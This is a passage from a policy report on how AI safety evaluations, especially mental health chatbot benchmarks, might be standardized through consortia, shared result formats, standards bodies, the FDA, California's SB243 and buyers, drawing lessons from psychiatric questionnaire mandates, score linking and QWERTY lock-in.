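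Bak-Coleman also cites Transluce's mental health evaluation. One of its coauthors had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the company's safety report on GPT-4o, a model Transluce then assessed. GPT-4o did badly, so there is no sign that the connection helped it. But the journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could easily do the same.

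AEF-1 bars a company from controlling its evaluator, but requires only disclosure when a competitor owns a share of the evaluator. Anthropic invested in the AI research company Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but the example shows why a list of permitted and forbidden relationships needs to include competitors.

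AEF-1's general requirement to disclose potential conflicts may cover some of these cases, so Bak-Coleman's examples show gaps in the checklist more than they prove that the standard permits secrecy. But people who fill in a form tend to answer only the questions on it, so adding three or four more would fix most of the problem.

Disclosure also can't change who hires the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still depend on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose. An evaluator who publishes harsh results may not get access to the next model. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks companies not to retaliate and calls for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

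### Shared formats for results

The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind Every Eval Ever, asks contributors to agree on even less. They can use any test and any judge as long as they record the results in the same file format. According to its *Introducing Evaluation Cards*, the coalition is hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group.

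Each record includes who produced a result, which model they tested, what settings they used and how to read the score, including whether a high number is good or bad. This would prevent confusion between a refusal rate and an over-refusal rate. The format can also hold whole conversations and ordered categories, so it could store VERA-MH's transcripts and ratings without reducing them to a single number.

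Batzner and colleagues collected comments from about 150 researchers and practitioners while designing the format. They included a field only if someone already reported it, most contributors thought it was needed to understand the score, and others could probably report it in future. Anyone can propose a change or submit a result, and a small group of maintainers settles disputes. When two groups report different scores for the same model and test, the database keeps both. Contributors can correct an error but can't quietly replace the old record.

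This openness had brought more than 200,000 results into the database by May 2026, but many have gaps. Of these results, 98% omit the service the evaluator used to reach the model. On average across the 31 formats, 23% of records include the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's replies vary. A stricter standard would have excluded most of the results, so Batzner and colleagues chose to accept them and leave the gaps visible.

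Records of individual answers can explain some disagreements between test results. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 tests on three models and compared each answer with the official results. On one test, the official answers from a model called Pythia were blank and scored zero, while the new answers contained text and scored slightly higher. On another, the two runs had used different questions because the software had changed how it sorted the data. The average scores alone would not have revealed these causes.

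People outside the coalition have begun to use the format. Drupal, the open-source website-building project, has proposed it as the basis for its own AI test results, with extra fields for local details. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how contributors can display a score on a model's public page with a link to the full record. Developers of medical and legal tests could do this without changing their questions.

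OpenEval proposes another shared format, which organizes results around individual test questions. Competing formats cause less trouble than competing tests, because software can convert one file into another if both contain the same information. But software can't recover a judge's name that is missing from the file or convert a VERA-MH rating into an Expert Safety Score.

### Whether members should write the test

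The consortia divide the work in different ways:

| Consortium | Who writes the rules | Who runs the test | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPC | Member companies, by vote | Vendors, with a certified auditor | A full report on every result |
| MLCommons | A working group from companies, universities and civil society | MLCommons, for official results | Grades, but not the hidden prompts |
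| CHAI | The coalition, which collects others' metrics | Mostly developers and buyers | Whatever they choose to publish |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Organizations that evaluate AI | Each evaluator | The evaluator's disclosures |
| EvalEval Coalition | Contributors, with maintainers settling disputes | Anyone | All submitted records |

Critics of consortia argue that members write rules to suit themselves. TPC-B is an example, since server companies voted for a test that made their products look better. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a related criticism of the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members often share funders and staff with one another and with the AI industry. Shared funding may explain why the forum's checklist is lenient about past employment, though it doesn't prove that a result is biased. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a forum member,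 warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

The usual defence of letting a consortium's members set the test is that nobody else will adopt it. DebitCredit was a good test with broad expert support, but vendors ignored its requirements until they had their own organization to enforce them. AEF-1 shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The forum's letter names Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists speakers from all three at the forum's launch.

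Both arguments have some truth, and the database council's history suggests a way to combine them. Its members got its benchmarks adopted, but its most important reform began when an outside consulting firm criticized Oracle and the press reported it. The firm could make that criticism because the council had required vendors to publish the details of their tests. A consortium for medical or mental health AI should therefore let companies take part, but require full reports and allow anyone to challenge a result.

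It could also separate advice from voting. When US heart associations write guidelines, according to Bak-Coleman, an expert with ties to an affected company can join the discussion but can't vote on the relevant recommendations. AI developers could likewise explain why a proposed test doesn't work on their systems, and clinicians and patients' representatives without such ties could then vote on the rubric and the pass mark.

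This matters more for safety benchmarks than it did for database benchmarks. Database companies had a strong reason to police one another, because a rival's inflated score could lose them sales. But a low pass mark for suicide risk would let every company advertise its chatbot as safe, and none would lose business by keeping quiet about the low standard. Customers could also notice if a database was slow, whereas few users in a crisis can tell whether a chatbot has left out something important.

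## Standards bodies, regulators and buyers

A consortium can persuade its members to use a common test, but it can't force anyone else to. Governments can require companies to use one, and large buyers have nearly as much power, because a company that wants the contract has to supply the evidence the buyer demands. By late 2026, however, official bodies had mostly written rules on how to test AI or run clinical trials, and there was little sign that their work had reduced the number of tests.

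### The ITU and WHO attempt at official medical benchmarks

The main attempt to create official benchmarks came from two United Nations agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets technical standards, and the World Health Organization (WHO). ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health* describes their joint focus group, which ran from July 2018 to September 2023. The group set out to create a standard way to assess AI for diagnosis, triage and treatment. According to the United Nations, it planned written guidelines and an online benchmarking platform.

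The focus group divided medicine into 24 topics, from malaria to dentistry, and set up a topic group of clinicians and AI developers for each. ITU's *AI4H use cases* (2023) explains that each topic group wrote a proposal for benchmarking AI on a particular task. The proposal had to cover the test data, the source of the right answers, the metrics and a plan for retiring the test. Separate working groups wrote common rules on areas such as ethics and clinical evaluation, so that the tuberculosis and dermatology groups, for example, didn't each have to write their own.

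This division of work was sensible but slow. The focus group didn't settle on a final template for the documents until autumn 2020, more than two years after it began, and the topic groups then had to fit their drafts to it. By the end, 15 topic groups had an approved document. The ITU archived the work of the other nine, including the groups for heart disease, diabetes and psychiatry.

The psychiatry group had started in January 2019 with one task. ITU's *TDD update (TG-Psy)* (2022) proposes that an AI system predict all of a child's psychiatric diagnoses from brain scans, recordings of brain activity, behavioural tests and basic facts such as age. Most earlier studies had only distinguished children with one disorder from healthy children, although more than 75% of children with a diagnosis have several.

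Psychiatrists often disagree about diagnoses, and the group hoped that AI would make diagnosis less subjective. But the right answers for its test also had to come from psychiatrists. The group planned to require several experts to agree on each diagnosis, which should remove some errors, but an AI system would still lose a mark for noticing something that all the experts had missed.

In January 2021 the group was still planning its benchmarking software. ITU's *TDD update (TG-Psy)*, from July 2023, is labelled "same as Meeting K", meaning the January 2021 meeting. By then ChatGPT had been released and people had begun to confide in it. The planned benchmark covered only the prediction of diagnoses, so even a finished version could not have tested those conversations.

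The group on symptom assessment came closer. Its leaders worked for Ada Health and Healthily, which make symptom checkers. According to the group's closing slides, published by the ITU, its doctors had assembled test cases, and the group had built some "toy AIs" and a tool for entering the cases. It had also written a 202-page specification, described in the slides as a "good foundation for next stage". The group commented on large language models only as it was closing, in its final report, ITU's *FG-AI4H Topic Description Document for the Topic Group on Symptom assessment* (2023).

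In July 2023 the ITU, the WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization launched a successor to the focus group, the ITU's Global Initiative on AI for Health. It aims to promote the use of AI in health, which is much broader than benchmarking, though its structure still allows for topic groups. The focus group claims two achievements in the conclusion of its final report, a body of guidance and a community of more than 1,000 experts. It doesn't claim that the benchmarking platform came into regular use.

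Official status would not have been enough to make the benchmarks widely used, because the ITU published the work as informative reports, which nobody has to follow. Language models had also changed what needed testing. Most of the topic groups chose narrow tasks such as detecting malaria, whereas people now ask a single chatbot about malaria, toothache and depression.

### Standards for how to test

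Later official work consists mostly of process standards, which cover how to carry out and document tests but not what the tests should contain. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC take this approach. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), covers how an organization should manage its AI systems, and their 42119 series covers testing methods. Neither prescribes test questions for a particular field, so a car maker and a mental health company can use both.

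NIST, the US standards agency, is writing a general framework for AI testing that it wants to fit with the ISO/IEC standards. The framework is one of NIST's "zero drafts", early texts that NIST offers to standards bodies, which may change them. NIST's outline would help an organization define its objectives and choose suitable ways to test whether its system meets them.

Standards can carry more legal weight in the European Union, where a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the matching part of the AI Act. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready.

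Even finished standards probably wouldn't settle which test to use for a chatbot, because they deal with subjects such as risk management, data quality and accuracy for many kinds of AI. The high-risk rules apply to many medical devices and to AI that helps judges interpret the law, but generally not to a chatbot for everyday conversation or a research tool for a private law firm.

NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, deals more directly with language models. NIST published it in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The guidance is voluntary and has three parts: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Two hospitals could follow every step and still choose different benchmarks, but readers should at least be able to see from their reports why the scores differ.

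The draft focuses on models' capabilities, although many of its practices also suit other kinds of test. In comments to NIST, researchers at Princeton University argued that accuracy is not enough and that evaluators should treat reliability as a separate objective. Reliability matters for safety because a chatbot that gives the right crisis advice nine times out of ten may have an excellent average score but still fail one user in ten.

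A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), could increase the number of tests. It offers organizations a four-stage method for developing assessments customized to their own needs. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this with "one-size-fits-all tests". A custom assessment makes sense for a hospital with unusual patients, but if 100 hospitals each built one, a company that sold to all of them would face 100 different tests.

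NIST also runs some common tests. In its AI Technology Evaluation programme, volunteers submit models and NIST supplies the data, metrics and scoring, according to its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*. Developers can't see the data beforehand. The FAQs list three initial tasks, which involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to add more, and it could test medical or mental health safety the same way if it had suitable test conversations.

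Governments have begun to coordinate their methods too. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the international network of government AI institutes (NAAIMES) has ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. According to NAAIMES (2026), the document doesn't cover how to build an evaluation, how to interpret the results, or attempts to trick a model into unsafe behaviour. Safety benchmarks differ most on these points.

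| Official work | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ITU and WHO topic documents | A proposed task, data and metrics for each topic | Whether anyone uses them |
| ISO/IEC standards | How to manage and test AI in general | Situations, rubric and threshold |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Steps for choosing, running and reporting benchmarks | Which benchmark to choose |
| NIST AI 200-2, the TEVV-Athlon (draft) | A method for designing an assessment | Everything in the assessment |
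| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | Data, metrics and scoring | Whether a developer takes part |
| NAAIMES best practice | How to run automated evaluations | How to build them and interpret the results |

### What the FDA's advisers wanted to see

A regulator can keep a product off the market until its maker supplies the evidence it requires. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has this power over medical devices, including software. By November 2025 it had authorized more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

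On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its advisory committee on digital health what evidence such a device should need. The discussion centred on a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who had refused therapy. The agency asked whether companies could use alternatives such as "benchmarking" or "model-based evaluation" to show benefits and risks.

FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that the committee wanted clinical trials with participants who resemble real patients, and doubted that a waiting list was a good comparison group. The committee also wanted companies to measure false negatives, which include crises that a chatbot fails to notice. The summary is short and mentions no particular benchmark. That doesn't mean the committee rejected benchmarks, but companies had no reason to converge on one after the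 meeting.

The committee became more demanding as the imaginary product became riskier:

| Proposed use | Evidence or limits the committee discussed |
|---|---|
| Prescription therapy for adults with depression | Trials that measure daily functioning as well as symptoms |
| Sale without prescription to people already diagnosed | Mild depression only; evidence equal to that for supervised use |
| Diagnosis and treatment of depression without a clinician | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses; extensive randomized trials |
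| Diagnosis and treatment of several conditions | A very high standard of evidence and long-term research |
| Use by children and adolescents | Large trials run by specialists; a design for each age group |

Clinical trials and benchmarks that use simulated patients work best together. Trials can show whether patients get better, which simulated conversations cannot, but they are much less informative about rare failures. If ten patients in a trial have a crisis and the chatbot misses one, the observed failure rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 45%. A benchmark with 1,000 simulated crises would give a far more precise figure, though only for simulated patients.

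Benchmarks are also easier to repeat. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose therapy chatbot reduced symptoms in a randomized trial, told the committee that developers must keep evaluating their systems as models change. He thought the FDA should audit that process rather than run continuous tests itself. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research nonprofit, considered it nearly impossible to evaluate a system that changes constantly.

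Companies can already submit plans for future changes to their AI for the FDA to review in advance. Such a plan could require the company to repeat a named safety test after every update and withdraw the update if the score fell. This would be a modest but practical use for a benchmark, because nobody can run a new trial every few months.

Two speakers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that the FDA require companies to provide an interface through which researchers, clinicians and patients could test the models, simulate crises and design safety benchmarks together. Another speaker asked for shared testing facilities. Either proposal would let outsiders test competing products in the same situations, but the committee had no power to adopt either one because it only advises the FDA.

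The committee did agree on a shared way of classifying devices by their impact and autonomy, as an early step towards common rules. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily had suggested the six levels of automation in self-driving cars as a model. A chatbot that reminds patients to do exercises set by their therapist would be at a low level, and one that diagnoses them would be at a high level. Each level could then have its own test, so there would be a clear reason for having several.

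At the time, Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* (2025) described the FDA as just beginning to develop its rules for these devices. A month after the meeting, the agency announced the TEMPO pilot, which lets selected makers of digital devices, including devices for behavioural health, supply them to Medicare patients while collecting data on real use. TEMPO continues the committee's emphasis on patient outcomes.

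### Why a wellness product can avoid these rules

All of this applies only to medical devices. The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not cover broadly available generative AI tools, although many people use them for emotional support.

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use. A company that sells a chatbot to treat depression needs the FDA's permission. If it sells similar software to help people relax or cope with everyday stress, the FDA may treat it as a low-risk wellness product and choose not to regulate it. The agency updated its policy on wellness products in January 2026 but kept this distinction.

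Slingshot AI, which makes a chatbot called Ash for stress and relationship problems, defended the distinction at the meeting. Its psychologist Thomas Hull argued that well-designed wellness products carry little risk and that existing guidance deals with the main dangers. He added that Ash repeatedly tells users it can't diagnose them. Zuckerman replied in effect that the two categories overlap, because a vulnerable person can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

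Zuckerman's objection seems right for safety testing. A user who becomes suicidal during a conversation about work stress needs the same help whatever the company wrote on its website. The distinction makes more sense for claims of benefit. A company that doesn't claim its product treats depression shouldn't need to run a trial to prove that it does, but the product could still have to pass a basic crisis test.

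The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) gives much more detailed guidance on what separates wellness products from medical devices. Under its *Digital Mental Health Technology*, software is a medical device if it has a medical purpose and does more than, for example, simply provide information. To have a medical purpose, the software must perform a clinical task, such as monitoring or treatment, and target a clinical condition or symptom.

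| Product | Medical purpose? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks mental performance in sport | No | Monitors the user, but not for a clinical condition |
| Tracks anxiety levels over time | Yes | Monitors a clinical symptom |
| Targets low mood, and people with diagnosable symptoms may use it | Yes | Treats a clinical symptom without naming depression |
| Targets mild low mood in people with cancer | Yes | The users already have a diagnosed medical condition |

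A company can't always avoid medical device rules by describing its product in milder terms. The MHRA also considers advertising, whether the health service uses the product and how people use it. If an app gives users a standard depression questionnaire and lets them continue whatever their score, this suggests the app is for people with a clinical condition. Devices in the lowest class still need little outside scrutiny, because manufacturers certify them themselves and register them with the MHRA. Higher classes need approval from an independent body.

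The UK has not chosen a chatbot benchmark either. The MHRA is working with NICE, which advises the health service on treatments, on a digital mental health project that runs from 2023 to autumn 2028. According to the MHRA, the project will lead to a British Standards Institution standard, due in early 2027. It will recommend how to design clinical studies, including the control group, the safety and effectiveness measures and the length of follow-up. This should make trials easier to compare, but each company will still be free to choose the conversations it uses to test its chatbot before a trial.

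### What California's chatbot law measures

State legislators have gone further than the FDA in one respect, by regulating chatbots that aren't medical devices. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* has applied since January 2026 to companion chatbots, which are designed for continuing social relationships. It requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation".

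The law doesn't name such a method. A clinician might choose a questionnaire such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, whose questions become more specific as the answers become more worrying. An engineer might choose a program that scans messages for signs of suicidal thoughts, after checking its results against clinicians' opinions. Both could plausibly call their method evidence-based, but the two methods would produce different numbers.

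A safety benchmark may not qualify, because the law refers to measuring suicidal thoughts and VERA-MH rates a chatbot's replies. A company could score well on VERA-MH and still need another method to find out how many of its real users are at risk.

Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* explains that from July 2027, companies must also send annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The reports must state how often the company referred users to a crisis service in the previous year and describe its protocols. The office will publish the data, which will allow comparisons between companies, but these could easily mislead.

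Suppose two apps each have 10,000 conversations a year in which the user is suicidal, and 10 million in which the user is not. App A is good at noticing suicidal users but refers more people who don't need a referral than App B does.

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of suicidal conversations it notices | 90% | 30% |
| Share of other conversations it flags by mistake | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Correct referrals | 9,000 | 3,000 |
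| Mistaken referrals | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| **Referrals in the annual report** | **19,000** | **4,000** |
| Suicidal conversations it misses | 1,000 | 7,000 |

The two apps have the same number of suicidal users, but App B misses seven times as many of them as App A does. Because App A reports almost five times as many referrals, a newspaper might wrongly conclude that it attracts or even creates more suicidal users.

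An earlier version of the bill would have required different evidence, including counts of how often the company detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up the subject, according to a California Legislature analysis. It would also have required regular outside audits and a public summary of their findings. An auditor could have checked how many crises an app missed, which a company's own count can't include. But the audits would have been comparable only if the auditors had used similar tests.

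Detection can also compromise users' privacy. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that companies may have to monitor conversations and keep sensitive mental health information to comply. Benchmarks with simulated users avoid this problem, so legislators who worry about privacy have a reason to prefer them for at least some of the evidence.

Oregon has since passed its own law, which requires companion apps to connect teenagers in crisis to human care. Lines for Life, a suicide-prevention nonprofit, welcomes a provision that will let the state measure the real effect of these safeguards over time, in *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps*. California and Oregon therefore both want to know what happens once a chatbot is in use. If they define a referral differently, a company will have to keep two sets of figures, and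 it may need more because other states are passing similar laws.

### What buyers ask for

A hospital or an employer can require a particular test without waiting for a new law, as Spring Health wants employers to do with VERA-MH. Purchasing contracts are usually private, so outsiders can't easily tell how many name a benchmark. The requirements that buyers and their advisers publish focus on approval, clinical results and cost.

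In England, a recommendation from NICE can help a digital therapy get into the health service. NIHR Maudsley BRC's *Phase 3 evaluation and guidance* lists the minimum requirements. The product must be approved as a medical device, meet the health service's criteria for digital technology and comply with NICE's evidence standards. Its maker must also document clinical and economic evidence.

NICE sometimes assesses all the products for the same need together, and may rank them. One group of experts examines all the evidence, so the products can be compared even if companies used different tests. This takes much longer than running a benchmark, and a chatbot may have changed by the time the guidance appears. Unlike a leaderboard, though, NICE can consider whether the evidence is relevant to actual patients.

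Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a government agency that funds health research, told the FDA's committee that US insurers want measurable improvements, lasting use and eventual savings, and that they now expect data from ordinary care as well as trials. Insurers tend to cover prescription products that the FDA has cleared, but at the time of the meeting they did not yet cover chatbots that work entirely on their own.

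The Peterson Health Technology Institute reviews published research to help insurers, employers and hospitals decide what to buy. Its director, Caroline Pearson, reported that self-guided digital tools helped people with mild to moderate depression or anxiety who had no other treatment. These tools generally saved money. Products that combined software with human care raised spending overall, but buyers liked them partly because the products could pass patients on to a person.

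These findings are useful to an insurer, but average symptom scores can hide a few badly handled crises, which is a good reason to add a crisis test to the contract.

Law firms have to rely more on their own judgment, because no regulator approves legal research tools before they go on sale. A firm could ask every bidder to complete Litig's disclosure form and then test each product on the same set of its own closed cases. If several firms asked for the form, vendors would have a stronger reason to sign Litig's charter. The trials would still differ between firms, since each would use its own clients' documents.

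### When a legal duty leads to one test

A legal duty can produce a single test, as it has for the fuel economy of cars in the United States. The law there gives the Environmental Protection Agency the power to choose the procedure that all carmakers must use, so buyers can compare the figures on window stickers. Europe uses a different procedure, so the same car gets a different figure there.

SB 243 lacks these conditions. It imposes a duty but lets each company choose its method, and no official body has to decide which methods are good enough. Courts might eventually settle the question, since injured users can sue, but each ruling would cover only one company's method in one case, and courts could accept several quite different methods.

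Companies also face more tests when duties apply to different groups of products. A company might run a clinical trial for the FDA, count referrals for California, and take a separate safety test for an employer. These requirements serve different purposes, so a single score should not replace them all. Companies waste effort when two states or two insurers ask for the same information but define it differently.

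Cost affects how hard companies push for a common test. A clinical trial is expensive, so a company has a strong reason to ask regulators in different countries to accept the same one. Benchmarks are much cheaper. If ten insurers each demanded a different test at VERA-MH's price of about $220, the company would owe about $2,200 and might pay it without objecting. The insurers would then have ten sets of scores they couldn't compare.

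California could improve its reports without requiring every company to use the same detection method. The Office of Suicide Prevention, or a laboratory working for it, could keep a hidden set of test conversations and run every company's detector on them. For each app, it would publish the share of suicidal conversations the detector detects and the share of other conversations it flags by mistake. The test conversations would have to resemble real ones closely, which is difficult. Companies would have to report their total number of conversations.

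The office could then estimate how many conversations involved a suicidal user. It would take an app's total referrals, subtract the mistaken ones expected if nobody were suicidal, and divide the result by the difference between the app's two referral rates. For App A this is (19,000 − 0.001 × 10,010,000) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 10,000, and for App B it is (4,000 − 0.0001 × 10,010,000) / (0.3 − 0.0001) = 10,000.

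## The costs of standardizing early

A regulator or large buyer that requires everyone to use the same safety benchmark might choose a poor one and then struggle to replace it. Psychiatry tried something similar in 2020, when two of the world's largest funders of mental health research announced which questionnaires they expected researchers to use. Critics warned of problems that an official AI benchmark could also cause.

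### The mandate for depression questionnaires

No blood test can measure depression, so researchers mostly ask people about their symptoms. *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* cites a 2006 count of more than 280 depression measures published since 1918. These measures often cover different symptoms. *When All Else Fails, Listen to the Patient* describes a 2017 study in which the psychologist Eiko Fried compared seven common scales and found that they covered 52 symptoms, with little overlap.

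The size of the overlap depends partly on how researchers group the questions. They often measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of symptoms that two scales share by the number that appear in either. If two scales cover ten symptoms each and share five, the index is 5/15, or 0.33. *Observer-Independent Assessment of Content Overlap in Mental Health Questionnaires* adapted Fried's method by having a GPT model group the questions. Adult depression scales averaged 0.57, which the paper calls moderate.

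In July 2020 Wellcome, a British research charity, and the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) announced plans to require four measures in the depression and anxiety research they fund. The PHQ-9 covers nine symptoms of depression in adults over the past two weeks, and the GAD-7 covers seven symptoms of anxiety. The RCADS covers both conditions in children, and the WHODAS measures how much health problems limit an adult's daily life.

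Miranda Wolpert of Wellcome argued that without common metrics, scientists can't know "if they are investigating the same or different things", as Dalzell reports in *Common metrics for mental health*. Wellcome's *Common metrics in mental health research* adds that common metrics could eventually let researchers combine data from many studies, which is often impossible now. *Building the Field with Harmonized and Context-Sensitive Measurement in Mental Health* (Krause, Gosling and colleagues, 2026) reports that mental health researchers use more than 4,200 outcome measures. Fewer than half of depression studies report results that others can pool.

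In *Prescribing measures*, Patalay and Fried agreed that common measures have obvious benefits but objected to making imperfect ones compulsory. They noted that the PHQ-9 began as a short screening questionnaire and may be unsuitable for tracking patients during treatment. It also leaves out anger and anxiety, which are common in depressed people and often go with worse outcomes. Wellcome particularly wanted to help young people, yet none of 81 school-based studies had used the RCADS, and only one had used the PHQ-9 and GAD-7.

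One objection to standardizing early is that studies using the same measure can agree because they share its omissions. If two trials of the same treatment use different scales and reach opposite conclusions, the disagreement is frustrating, but it shows researchers that the result may depend on the scale. If both trials use the same scale and agree, nobody may notice that the treatment helps only with the symptoms on that scale. Similarly, two laboratories that used the same suicide-risk test would agree that a chatbot was safe even if the test left out the situations the chatbot handled worst.

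Patalay and Fried also feared that journals and grant reviewers would favour studies that used the chosen scales, whatever their quality. Long-running studies might then change scales to keep their funding, which would break the continuity of their data. Patalay and Fried doubted that the funders could easily reverse the decision.

Wellcome's current rules address some of these objections. Researchers must use at least one of the measures where relevant, but they can add others, need not make the required one their main outcome, and can ask for an exception. They must also report the answer to every question, because two people with the same total score may have quite different symptoms. But a large survey may have room for only a few questions, and Patalay and Fried had already warned that a required scale could then crowd out a more suitable one.

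The mandate has since spread beyond its original funders, as the critics expected. *Common measures in mental health* (Farber, Gage and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a joint initiative by funders and journals, but this doesn't show that the journals reject studies that use other scales. Nobody seems to have measured whether the policy has made studies easier to compare or narrowed what they investigate.

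Evidence on the measures themselves is also arriving late. Wellcome has commissioned regularly updated reviews of how well all four work in different populations. Patalay and Fried had wanted this evidence before the mandate, but the reviews were still being planned when Krause and colleagues described them in July 2026. Krause and colleagues call the four measures a "pragmatic starting point".

*What Your Scores Mean*, an article by Curley on an advocacy site, reports that in a recent *JAMA Psychiatry* study, only about half of participants from the general public and fewer than a fifth of clinical participants interpreted the PHQ as its developers intended. If that is right, the mandate will repeat this misunderstanding in many more studies.

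Leaving researchers to choose doesn't prevent this kind of problem. *Depression sum-scores don't add up* points out that most depression research has relied on a few old scales, such as the Hamilton scale, despite its poor inter-rater reliability. Even when no funder imposes a weak measure, researchers can settle on it simply because earlier researchers used it.

### Converting scores instead of choosing one scale

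Score linking lets researchers keep several scales and still compare the results. They build a table or formula that converts a score on one scale into a score on another. In the simplest design, the same people answer both questionnaires.

*Establishing a common metric for patient-reported outcomes in cancer patients* links patients' 0-to-10 ratings of their symptoms to PROMIS, a set of scales with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A rating of 0 corresponded to about 38 on PROMIS, and a rating of 10 to about 73. Before making the conversion tables, the researchers checked that both scales measured the same thing and that their scores rose and fell together. They also checked that the relation was similar for men and women and across ages.

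Researchers can also link scales through the questions they share. *Approaches to protocol standardization and data harmonization in the ECHO-wide cohort study* explains how this works for depression. Researchers put all the answers into one dataset, use the shared questions to define a common scale, and estimate where every other question belongs on it. For instance, people with mild depression may report poor sleep, while thoughts of death usually suggest more severe depression. Once researchers have placed the questions, they can estimate a person's level of depression from whichever ones that person answered.

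Researchers have already linked the PHQ-9 and at least five other depression questionnaires to the PROMIS scale, according to *Cross-Sectional Reference Data From 29 European Countries*. In *Standardization of health outcomes assessment for depression and anxiety*, an international group of 24 experts recommended both a set of questionnaires and a method for making scores from different questionnaires comparable.

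AI researchers could try linking scores in the same way. Suppose 40 chatbots take two suicide-risk tests. On Test A they average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and on Test B they average 40 with a standard deviation of 20. A simple link matches scores that are the same number of standard deviations from each test's average, so B = 40 + (20/10) × (A − 70). A chatbot that scores 80 on Test A should score about 60 on Test B.

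Anyone can calculate this conversion formula, even for two tests that are barely related. The typical error in a converted score is 20 × √(2(1 − *r*)), where *r* is the correlation between the tests. With a correlation of 0.95, the error is about 6 points. With 0.6, it is about 18 points, almost as large as the ordinary differences between chatbots on Test B. Two judges in the CARE-MH study had a rank correlation of only 0.61 on safety, so a conversion between their marks would not be much use.

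Linking scores from different tests is also harder for chatbots than for questionnaires. Thousands of patients can answer both questionnaires, but there are far fewer chatbots, and many of them run on the same models. Developers can also train a chatbot for Test A without improving its score on Test B, which would make the conversion between the two scores wrong. *Can a linking crosswalk table be applied to a different population* examines whether a table for two depression scales works for people whose data weren't used to build it. A table for AI tests would need a similar check for each new generation of models.

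Linking also cannot help when two tests measure different things. In the first version of NOHARM, systems that scored well on Restraint tended to score badly on Completeness, so a table converting one score into the other would equate two opposite strengths. Linking may be most useful for connecting an old version of a test with its replacement, because both have the same purpose.

### Why users may stay with a worse standard

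*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four ways to make products work together: users can choose independently, follow a leader, negotiate in a standards body, or use converters. Any of the first three can leave users with one standard, and economists have long argued about whether it will be a good one.

The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), its inventor arranged the keys to stop an early typewriter from jamming. Other designs soon avoided the problem, and the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. But when people began to learn touch typing, they learned it on QWERTY keyboards.

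David gives three reasons why this small lead led to lock-in:

- A keyboard is useful to an office only if typists know its layout.
- Each new QWERTY typist gave offices another reason to buy QWERTY machines, which in turn encouraged more typists to learn the layout.
- Typists couldn't easily relearn their skill, whereas manufacturers could cheaply rearrange the keys.

Each published score makes a safety benchmark more useful for comparison, and a company that switches benchmarks can no longer compare its new chatbot with its old ones. But running another benchmark is much cheaper than retraining a typist on a new keyboard layout. Lock-in is therefore more likely to come from habit, or from a law or contract that names a particular benchmark, than from the cost of testing.

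Economists still dispute whether QWERTY is inferior. Puffert's *Path Dependence* recounts that Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found serious faults in the experiments favouring the rival Dvorak keyboard, and cited other studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2–6% at most. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) cites laboratory experiments by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan in which participants never stayed with an inferior product. Lock-in may therefore be less common than David suggested, though participants in an experiment can switch products more easily than a legislature can amend a law.

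The economist Brian Arthur showed how lock-in to an inferior product could happen even when everyone makes a sensible choice. In one of Arthur's examples, two products become more valuable as more people use them:

| People who already use the product | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of Product A to the next user | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Value of Product B to the next user | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

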